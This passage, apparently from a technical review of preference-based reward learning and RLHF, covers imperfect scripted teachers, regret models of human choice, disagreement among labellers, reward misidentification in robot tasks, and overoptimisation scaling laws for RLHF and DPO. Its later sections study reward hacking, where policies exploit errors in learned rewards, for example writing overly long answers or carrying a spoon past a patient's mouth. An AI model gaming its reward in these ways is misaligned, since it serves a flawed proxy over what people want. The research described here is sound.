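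Liang and colleagues added a bonus for visiting states where the reward networks disagree, so that the agent produces clips worth asking about. This raised the result on the sweeping task to 100%. But they ran each version only five times, and PEBBLE's results varied so much that a single failed run could account for the difference.

### Teachers who make mistakes

Scripted teachers let researchers run hundreds of experiments, but a perfect one is unrealistic. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with five kinds of imperfect teacher:

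- **Noisy:** follows the Bradley–Terry model, so close calls often go the wrong way.
- **Mistaken:** gives the opposite answer 10% of the time.
- **Short-sighted:** weights the end of the clip more heavily, so that a reward ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as one at the end.
- **Skipping:** declines to answer when both clips are poor.
- **Tying:** calls a tie when the sums are close.

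Skipped questions and ties did little harm, and they helped on a four-legged walking task. The noisy and mistaken teachers often made both PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method perform poorly. Label smoothing, a standard technique that makes a network less confident in its labels, did not help.

*B-Pref* also compared ways of choosing questions. On the four-legged task, asking about uncertain pairs worked better than asking at random, although the teacher judged more of those pairs to be ties. PEBBLE's tests showed no such gain on easier tasks, and in 2017 the same idea had sometimes hurt performance. Choosing questions by uncertainty seems worth trying on hard tasks, but it does not reliably help.

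*B-Pref*'s noise models are still in use, for example in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), so it matters how well scripted teachers stand in for people. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this directly by training the same method on scripted and human labels. Across seven datasets, the average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. Most scores barely changed, but the score on one walking task fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Scripted labels probably give slightly optimistic results on average, and sometimes the gap is larger.

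Studies with people remain small. In *LEMUR* (2026), two of the researchers each labelled 200 pairs in under 30 minutes. One wanted a simulated runner to go fast and the other wanted it to save effort, and the resulting gaits were visibly different. *CRED* (2026), which tests a way of choosing which questions to ask, recruited 25 participants from a university campus, but each answered only six questions per task.

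### Labelling data that already exists

Offline methods use a fixed set of recorded trajectories, without letting the agent practise. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only ten labels per task, so choosing which behaviours to compare is very important.

They argue that disagreement about rewards is the wrong guide. Suppose two actions lead to a dead end and the reward networks disagree strongly about both. A question about them would improve the reward model, but no good policy goes there anyway. OPRIDE therefore trains a value function V for each reward network and looks for the two trajectories that maximise

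|(Vᵢ(τ₁) − Vⱼ(τ₁)) − (Vᵢ(τ₂) − Vⱼ(τ₂))|

Suppose one value function assigns 8 to τ₁ and 3 to τ₂, and another assigns them 4 and 6. Then τ₁ scores 5 higher under the first and τ₂ scores 2 higher under the second, so the expression equals 7.

Once it has the answers, OPRIDE calculates a reward for every recorded step and trains a policy on the steps and their rewards. Where the value functions' estimates differ most, it uses a smaller discount factor, so that uncertain future rewards count for less.

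With ten scripted labels, OPRIDE's scores on ten Meta-World tasks average 67, compared with 57 for the next-best method. But Yang and colleagues also ran the same offline algorithm with meaningless rewards:

| Task | Zero reward everywhere | True reward with its sign reversed | OPRIDE, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 4.6 | 59.1 |
| Push around a wall | 81.9 | 17.6 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
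| Sweep | 29.0 | 24.9 | 78.5 |

The labels clearly help with sweeping, but they add almost nothing to pushing, and in soccer a reversed reward does nearly as well. Offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so a few competent recordings can produce a decent score with almost any reward. A fixed set of labels also does less damage here than it did in Pong, probably because staying close to the recordings keeps the agent mostly in situations that the labels cover. The same constraint prevents the agent from discovering behaviour very different from the recordings.

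Yang and colleagues also tested OPRIDE with 15 people on five Atari games, where it beat four other methods. Each person made 50 comparisons per game, which would give up to 750 labels per game if the researchers pooled them, so the test does not show that ten human labels are enough.

Labels from old tasks may also help with new ones. For *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 human labels for each of a few source tasks and none for the target task. They reasoned that people tend to prefer direct approaches and smooth movements whatever the task. Their system represents each labelled pair by the difference between its two clips, in a learned space shared across tasks. It labels a new pair by a weighted vote of the most similar source pairs, and gives the new pair less weight in training when the vote is split or the similarity is weak.

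The labels used to train the competing methods came from the true reward, although the abstract describes the result as matching or exceeding methods trained with real human feedback. If anything, this makes the competing methods stronger. Success fell by 5 to 15 percentage points when the source and target tasks used different robots. On a real arm, policies trained in simulation stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object to a container in 6 of 10, while an earlier transfer method succeeded in 2 and 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may fail when a new task depends on a quality that none of the old tasks involved.

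### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can replace the human labeller. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) gives such a model a one-line goal and two images from the agent's experience. The model first describes how well each image achieves the goal, then uses a second prompt to turn that description into a label.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from the same prompt in *SPEAR* and found two faults. The answers depended on the order of the clips, often favouring the second, and details from one clip turned up in the description of the other. *SPEAR* therefore has the model describe each clip separately before comparing them, and lets it abstain when it cannot detect a clear difference. Abstentions are common and use up a query just as answers do, so a small network predicts how likely an answer is for each pair. The system multiplies that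 probability by how informative the answer would be, and queries the model on the pairs with the highest products. To get past the early twitching, the agent first trains on a rough reward that the model writes as code, then switches to the learned reward once its performance stops improving.

On six Meta-World tasks, SPEAR's average success rate was 88%, compared with 65% for RL-VLM-F and 46% for a reward written entirely as code. Nearly nine tenths of its lead over RL-VLM-F came from two tasks, opening a drawer (87% vs. 11%) and pressing a button (58% vs. 13%). On the other four, RL-VLM-F already succeeded at least 81% of the time. Wu and colleagues also used SPEAR to train a real two-armed robot on three tasks.

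Pairwise comparison suits people because they find scoring hard, but scoring may not be as hard for a vision-language model. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that absolute ratings make better use of each query. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri and Kawada (2026) have the model rank several outcomes at once and describe the results as competitive with pairwise labels.

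These labels save human time, but they depend on how the model interprets a short description of the goal. A person who watches the clips can object to something that nobody thought to write down, such as a drawer that slams. Success rates don't capture such objections, because a slammed drawer may still count as a success.

One way to limit the harm from wrong labels is to use the labels only to guide learning. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses them to learn a shaping potential, so wrong labels may slow learning but leave the optimal policies unchanged. The designer still has to supply the underlying task reward.

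## What does a person's choice between two clips say about the reward?

The comparison methods described so far mostly assume that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, known as its partial return. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, and two clips of three steps each start four steps from the goal. In one clip the robot walks towards the goal and ends one step away. In the other it walks away and ends seven steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −3, so under this assumption people should choose each clip half the time. But most people would presumably choose the clip in which the robot gets closer.

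### Judging decisions by their regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, which is the return that the robot's choices cost it compared with acting as well as possible. When each action has only one possible outcome, the formula is

regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end))

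where V\* is the value of a state under the best policy. Without discounting, a place d steps from the goal has a value of −d. The first clip therefore has a regret of −4 − (−3 − 1) = 0, and the second has a regret of −4 − (−3 − 7) = 6. The model keeps the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model but applies it to the difference in regret, so it predicts that 99.8% of answers will favour the first clip.

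When outcomes are random, the regret of a step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), which doesn't depend on how the random outcome turned out. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it still has positive regret if buying the ticket was a bad choice in expectation.

Knox and colleagues taught online participants a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid to see which model describes people better. A van earned $50 at its destination, lost $50 if it hit a sheep, and paid $1 or $2 per move depending on the road surface. Coins and roadblocks changed the cost of a move by $1. Participants learned these amounts, drove the van themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After removing people who seemed not to understand the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

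Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip that left the van better placed. The regret model also predicted their answers better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave, so neither model predicts single answers well.

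The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With about 20 to 90 answers, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the partial-return model, but with about 180 or more, both always did. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those comparisons, it did worse than a random policy. The regret model is harder to fit because V\* changes with every candidate reward, so Knox and colleagues approximated V\* using policies they had prepared in advance.

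### What the wrong model learns

Many systems learn rewards from human choices by assuming that people compare the clips' summed rewards. These systems work well, which is puzzling if people judge by regret instead. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed that if people do judge by regret, such a system learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse action.

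In the example, a step towards the goal has a reward of −1 but leads to a state whose value is 1 higher, so its advantage is 0. A step away also has a reward of −1 but leads to a state whose value is 1 lower, so its advantage is −2. The advantages of three steps away sum to −6, the negative of the regret. A network that assigns 0 to steps towards the goal and −2 to steps away therefore fits the answers perfectly, although the true reward is −1 for every step.

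A robot that uses these scores as its reward still goes to the goal. It also learns faster, because a bad step brings an immediate penalty. The scores equal the true reward plus a potential-based shaping term, with the optimal values as the potential. This is probably part of why the partial-return model works well in practice.

The zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Scores of 1.5 and −0.5 fit the answers as well as 0 and −2, but they let a robot get a total reward of 1 by stepping towards the goal and back. Without discounting, its best policy is to repeat this forever instead of reaching the goal.

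Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grids. They compared using the learned scores as a reward against taking the highest-scoring action in each state, which ignores the zero point. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers had correctly predicted the better method from whether the agent could gain by going round in a loop. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, when nothing more happens, moves the zero point closer to where it should be, but not all the way.

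Even exact advantages can mislead a robot once the environment changes, as in the earlier example of the blocked corridor.

### When people misjudge what comes next

The regret model assumes that people know which actions are best. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a person who wrongly believes that a robot leaving a grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to a treasure. The person therefore prefers clips in which the robot heads left. An algorithm that uses the true layout and assumes the person knows it will infer that the left edge is rewarding in itself. Observers of demonstrations make the same kind of error when they wrongly assume that a person knows a coffee machine is broken.

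Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its bootstrapped return, the sum of its rewards plus V(end), where V is the person's estimate of the reward still to come. The algorithm learns the reward and V together. Clips can be any length, and a choice between two single states depends only on V, so the algorithm can separate the person's expectations from the reward. In the grid, the mistaken belief ends up in V, which the designer can discard while keeping the reward.

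They proved that this reward ranks possible futures as the person would, even if the person's beliefs are wrong. But the proof assumes the person expects the effects of any clip to fade eventually, and that assumption would fail for a clip in which the robot permanently breaks a vase.

Which model people follow also depends on what the researcher asks. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) used the delivery game again but replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" for some groups of nine people. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but chance could explain that shift.

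Training people to calculate either regret or partial return had a clearer effect on their answers. The rewards learned from those answers were better after training in regret and worse after training in partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out, such as the zero point. When people trained in regret moved to a different game, their answers fit the regret model no better than those of untrained people, possibly because the training had tired them. Every participant in these experiments had learned the true reward beforehand, so it's unclear how much the wording or training would help when only the person knows what they want.

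### Learning a policy without a reward

If people's answers mainly reflect which actions are good, an algorithm can use them to train a policy directly. Hejna and colleagues did this in 2023 with contrastive preference learning. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, explain that the method relies on the link between the optimal advantage and the optimal policy. As in AIRL, the advantage corresponds to the logarithm of the action's probability. The method therefore scores a clip by summing α log π(a|s) over its steps, where π is the policy in training and α is a constant. It then adjusts the policy until these scores predict people's answers.

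With α = 1 and no discounting, a policy that steps towards the goal half the time gives the two clips from the start of this section the same score and predicts a 50:50 split. If it steps towards the goal 60% of the time, the odds in favour of the first clip are (0.6 / 0.4)³, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. Fitting the policy to the answers therefore makes it step towards the goal more often, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation similarly trains language models without a reward model. The drawback, as with GAIL, is that the designer has no reward to reuse.

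Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, also do without a reward model, but they doubt that people can always tell what the best policy would do. They assume that a person judges a clip by its rewards plus a rough guess of how well the current policy would do afterwards. Their algorithm asks about each pair many times. If 37 out of 50 answers favour the first clip, reversing the logistic formula gives an estimated difference in return of ln(37 / 13), or about 1.05. The algorithm then makes the first clip's actions more likely by an amount that depends on this difference, and limits the size of each change.

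The best clip length is a compromise. A person's choice between short clips depends heavily on their guess about the future, while longer clips allow fewer comparisons in the same viewing time. With a discount factor of 0.99, lengthening clips from 5 steps to 50 reduces the weight on errors in the guess from 0.96 to 0.61, but makes the bound on the sampling error about 3.2 times as large.

In three simulated movement tasks, SP3O with a suitable clip length beat three other methods without reward models on the longest runs. A program answered the queries using the true reward, and it used what actually happened in the rest of the run as its prediction of the future. With runs of 1,000 steps and clips of 20, the set-up needs more than 11 million answers. Assmus and colleagues accept that the method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to get, so it is probably more useful with automated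 judges than with people.

### When people disagree

All of these models can fail if the people answering want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) studied this as a problem of hidden context, meaning something that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who gave each answer.

Suppose half the people in an office want the coffee robot to hurry and half want it to go slowly. They compare four clips, each pair equally often, and always answer according to their own ranking. Fitting one Bradley–Terry score per clip to the pooled answers gives:

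| Clip | Rank among people who want speed | Rank among people who want slowness | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 0.53 |
| Medium, with a pointless pause | 3 | 3 | −0.53 |
| Slow | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The fitted scores rank the clips by how many comparisons they win. The medium clip wins half its comparisons with the fast and slow clips, and all its comparisons with the clip that has a pause. It gets the highest score although it is nobody's favourite, and the ranking as a whole matches neither group's. The office may want a compromise, but the designer has not chosen one, and nothing in the data shows that the ranking is one.

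The result also depends on who answers most. If people who want speed give more than two thirds of the answers, the fitted ranking matches theirs exactly. Lin and Brown proved more generally that the fitted ranking matches one group's ranking once that group's share of the data is large enough.

They also proved that pooling preserves what everyone agrees on. If each person's penalty for unsafe behaviour outweighs all their other aims, the pooled reward ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. For trajectories of 50 steps with other rewards between −1 and 1, a penalty above 100 is enough.

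A designer might therefore add the pooled reward to a new task's reward to make the agent safe, but this would also add the majority's aims. In one test, most of the data came from simulated users who wanted a runner to stand still, and the learned reward favoured standing still as well as avoiding forbidden areas. The preference for standing still would interfere with a new task that requires running.

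Lin and Brown instead learn a range of skills from the different users' answers, then train a second policy to choose among the skills for the new task. Because every user avoids unsafe behaviour, the skills should avoid it too. In their experiments, this substantially reduced safety violations, and task performance was close to that of methods given the true safety signal. The method requires knowing which answers came from the same user, but not what each user wants.

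*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains four reward networks, called experts, and another network that sets how much weight each expert gets for a given clip. With labels from 100 people, policies for six simulated walking and running tasks scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 for the same design with a single expert. With labels from ten people, the gap was negligible. On robot-arm tasks, the average was 74.6% with four experts and 73.4% with one, and the single-expert version did better at opening a door.

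These results suggest that several experts help when the labels are varied. PrefMoE can learn to judge different kinds of movement by different criteria. However, its weights depend on the clip and not on the person, so it makes the same prediction for two people who disagree about a pair because one wants speed and the other wants care.

### Slips, ties and clips that people cannot compare

One person may also answer the same question differently on different days. Yuan and colleagues simulated this by reversing an extra 30% of the labels that were not ties. PrefMoE kept 88% of its original score, and the single-expert version kept 74%. A method that filters out suspicious labels lost even fewer points per reversed label, but it started from a much lower score. On some robot-arm tasks without added errors, filtering worsened the results, probably because it discarded honest answers about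 clips that were hard to tell apart.

Ties are harder to interpret. Counting "same" as half a vote for each clip makes sense if the clips are equally good. But a person might also say "same" because one clip is faster, the other is gentler, and they haven't settled how to trade speed for gentleness. Slightly improving one clip, for example by making the fast robot a little faster, is one way to distinguish these cases. If the clips were equally good, the person should now prefer the improved one. If they still can't choose, the clips are incomparable, and a single score per clip cannot represent this. Knox and colleagues left out "can't tell" answers in 2022, as Christiano and colleagues had, so the fitted reward still ranks such clips without evidence of how people would rank them.

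### What comparisons leave open

Even perfectly consistent answers can leave the best policy undetermined. Suppose a robot can take a safe route worth 0, or a shortcut that is equally likely to gain 9 or lose 10. People who judge by partial return prefer a successful shortcut to the safe route, and the safe route to a failed shortcut. They would give the same answers if success were worth 11, but the shortcut would then be better on average. Occasional mistakes can help, as they do in demonstrations, because their frequency shows how large the differences in return are.

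People who judge by regret and make no mistakes would settle the question, because they would prefer the shortcut, whether or not it succeeds, exactly when it is worth the risk. Knox and colleagues proved in 2022 that unlimited answers of this kind always identify the optimal policies, even when the discount factor is unknown. If people judge by partial return instead, their choices between single-step clips give no information about the discount factor.

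Comparisons may also fail to show which moment in a clip earned the reward. If every clip in which the robot reaches for a cup also shows it lifting the cup, either action could have earned the reward. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people for reasons as well as choices, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and trained the network to predict both. They also penalised large rewards and sudden changes from step to step. After 350 questions about a simulated off-road robot, adding the learned reward to the task reward raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. This shows that the human feedback helped, but not how much of the gain came from the reasons.

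## What happens when an agent is trained hard on a learned reward?

A learned reward can be accurate almost everywhere and still produce bad behaviour. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 behaviours. Of these, 999 are worth 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The last is worth 0, but the reward model scores it 10. The mean error is only 10 / 1,000 = 0.01, but an agent that maximises the learned reward will choose the behaviour worth 0.

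Training searches for behaviours with high scores, and a behaviour can score highly because it is good or because the learned reward overestimates its value. The harder the search, the more likely it is to find a behaviour whose value is badly overestimated. At some point, performance on the true objective starts to fall while the learned reward keeps rising. Researchers call training past that point overoptimisation.

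### When is a small error good enough?

An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem, because a random sample of 100 behaviours has about a 90% chance of leaving out the overrated one.

A low enough mean error guarantees a good result, but how low depends on the data. Let ε be the mean error over the data and p the frequency of its rarest behaviour. An error of size e on any behaviour adds at least p × e to the mean, so no single error can exceed ε/p. At worst, the model overrates the behaviour the agent chooses by ε/p and underrates the best behaviour by the same amount, so the agent loses at most 2ε/p. In the example, this bound is 2 × 0.01 / 0.001 = 20, which is too large to be useful. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the mean error would have to be below 0.00005.

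For any error above zero, some datasets contain a terrible behaviour so rarely that the learned reward can misjudge it without exceeding that error. In realistic tasks p is practically zero, because no dataset includes every way to move a robot arm or answer a question.

The other option is to limit how far the agent can move away from the data. If the agent can make each behaviour at most twice as common as it was in the data, it will choose the overrated one 0.2% of the time and lose 0.002 on average. The limit also stops the agent from concentrating on the best behaviours.

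### Rewards that depend on the wrong features

Real reward models make mistakes of this kind even with plenty of data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They generated trajectories by adding random actions to an expert policy, and used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true one.

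| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the policy that failed scored higher under the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward, so poor reinforcement learning doesn't explain the failures. In the reaching task, the failed policy scored 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4.

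In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Faster joint movement came with slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The spinning arm moved far faster than anything in the data, and at that speed the small weight outweighed everything else. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model therefore learned to reward moving the spoon in that direction instead of being close to the mouth, so the robot carried the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head.

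Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. Scratching improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that recorded whether a successful scratch had just occurred. Even with more data and a larger network, the model had not learned to infer this from positions and forces.

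A learned reward can also fail when the reward model lacks an input it needs. In one version of the feeding task, hiding the food from the reward model cut the agent's success rate from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the hidden information was necessary for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

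Accuracy on new pairs was a poor guide to policy quality throughout. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the labels, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data. This makes sense if most pairs are easy, because a model can distinguish feeding from spilling in nearly every pair without having learned anything about what happens behind the patient's head.

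These experiments test the learned reward under harsher conditions than some real uses, because all the comparisons were collected before the agent started training. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar failure in Pong when they collected their comparisons at the start of training.

### Training language models

The largest use of learned rewards is in training language models, where the method is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure:

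1. Fine-tune a language model on good example answers. This is behavioural cloning.
2. Have the model write two answers to each of many prompts, ask people which is better, and fit a reward model to their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number.
3. Use reinforcement learning to make the language model write answers with high scores.

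The whole answer gets one reward, rather than one for each word. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this procedure to turn GPT-3, which could continue a text but often ignored instructions, into InstructGPT.

The third step includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a prompt x and a response y, training maximises

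average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward model, π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the responses that π writes. It is zero when the two models are the same. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and the new one gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

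This objective has an exact solution. Define a policy

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and substituting for r turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore the starting model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its score.

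Suppose a model starts out giving the 1,000 responses from the first example equally often. The solution shows what each β does to the overrated response, and to a response that is truly better than the ordinary ones by 1:

| β | Share of the overrated response | Frequency of a truly better response, relative to an ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 2.7 times |
| 2 | 8% | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 2% | 1.4 times |

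A stronger penalty protects against errors in the learned reward, but it also prevents most of the real improvement. Designers have to choose the penalty's strength, β, without knowing where the errors are.

A reward model's scores can also be too close together to be useful. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when the starting model's responses all get nearly the same score. A reward model that ranks every response correctly but separates them by 0.01 can therefore improve the language model more slowly than one that makes some mistakes but clearly separates good responses from bad ones. The spread of scores depends on which responses the language model tends to write, so the best reward model for one language model may not be the best for another.

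### How the true score rises and falls

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, then optimised a language model against each one and tracked the gold score of its responses.

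They optimised either by reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, or by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking from 1,000 responses gives about 5.9.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the curves:

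- **Best-of-n:** gold score = d(a − b d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** gold score = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Roughly, a sets the initial gain and b sets how quickly errors reduce it. Setting the derivatives to zero gives peaks at d = a / 2b and d = exp(a/b − 1). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 responses, with a gold score of 1.25. By d = 5, the whole gain is gone.

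Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so the language model could optimise against them for longer. Larger language models gained less from the training because they started out better, but their scores peaked at almost the same divergence as those of smaller models.

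Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the score equals the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any increase in the score is real improvement and half is noise, so the true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers in the training data are better, the reward model may keep favoring length in answers far longer than any it was trained on, and the language model learns to write overly long answers.

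The gold model is convenient, but it limits the study to measuring only the gap between a reward model and its labels. People's labels can also differ from what they want, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, so the true curves for human judges could be worse.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped, but they found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one: the best achievable gain grows roughly as

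√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence.

The formula comes from treating training as a choice among random draws. If the quality of responses follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. These averages grow roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the agent has no information about the rest. M therefore limits how many draws the agent can usefully choose among, and K limits how strongly it can favour its choice.

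Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. So the gain clearly grows very slowly with data, but this result barely distinguishes √log M from log M. The advantage of √log M is clearer for the larger reward models.

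If the formula is right, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. It also implies that the limit on KL divergence should grow with log M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify raising the limit by about 2.3. Training beyond that gains little, because the extra divergence can only exploit differences that the data don't support. But these experiments selected from responses that a fixed model had already written, so the formula might not hold as well when training changes the model.

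### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require adding up every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ becomes

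P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h(y₁) − h(y₂)))), where h(y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

DPO adjusts π to minimise −log P for the preferred responses. This is the usual loss for a reward model, except that the score comes from the language model's own probabilities. With enough human data that follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO produces the same policy that RLHF is meant to find. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues.

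DPO needs less computation than reinforcement learning, is more stable, and doesn't need new responses during training, but it can still overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two similar methods, using seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries. As the KL divergence rose, the win rate again went up and then down. With weak penalties, the models often performed best after a quarter of the first pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these curves well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula.

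The loss explains part of this. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other. Then h(y₁) − h(y₂) is 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.14, and P is only 53%. For P to reach 90%, the ratio of the two probabilities must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. If the data contain only one judgement of that pair, the loss keeps falling however large the ratio becomes. IPO, one of the two other methods, trains towards a fixed gap instead, and it was less prone to overoptimisation.

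Most possible responses also never appear in the data. Suppose there are three possible responses, and people have compared only the first two, preferring each once. The DPO loss is lowest when the probabilities of the first two have changed by the same factor. If all three started out equally likely, probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% fit as well as 1%, 1% and 98%, even though nobody has judged the third response. In RLHF, a reward model may score an unseen response wrongly, but reinforcement learning can favour that response only after the model has produced it. DPO can shift probability to unseen responses that the model never produces during training.

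Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found no clear link, among models of the same size, between how accurately a model's implied reward predicted preferences and how good its summaries were.

### Which remedies help?

**Fresh labels.** As in Christiano and colleagues' method, people can keep comparing the agent's new behaviour during training. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, and each stage starts with an equally good new reward model, the gold score is

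k × (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)) = d(a − b ln d) + b d ln k

The gain grows with ln k, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from four to eight. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that the distances add up and that a and b stay the same. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining on new feedback slows overoptimisation but helps less each time. Fresh labels are probably still the most dependable remedy because they correct the reward model on exactly the behaviour that the search has found, although people may not notice flaws in behaviour that looks good.

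**Ensembles and pessimism.** Several reward models trained on the same data (an ensemble) may give similar scores to ordinary responses and different scores to strange ones. Suppose three models score an ordinary response 4, 4 and 5, and a strange one 12, 1 and 2. The strange response has the higher average, 5.0 to 4.3, but the ordinary one has the higher minimum, 4 to 1. Using the minimum is a pessimistic rule, since it assumes the worst where the scores differ. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimism reduced overoptimisation, and a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that a pessimistic method can succeed where ordinary training fails, if the data cover good behaviour well enough. But if all three models have learned that longer is better, they will all give a long, empty answer a high score. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate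 but do not eliminate" the problem.

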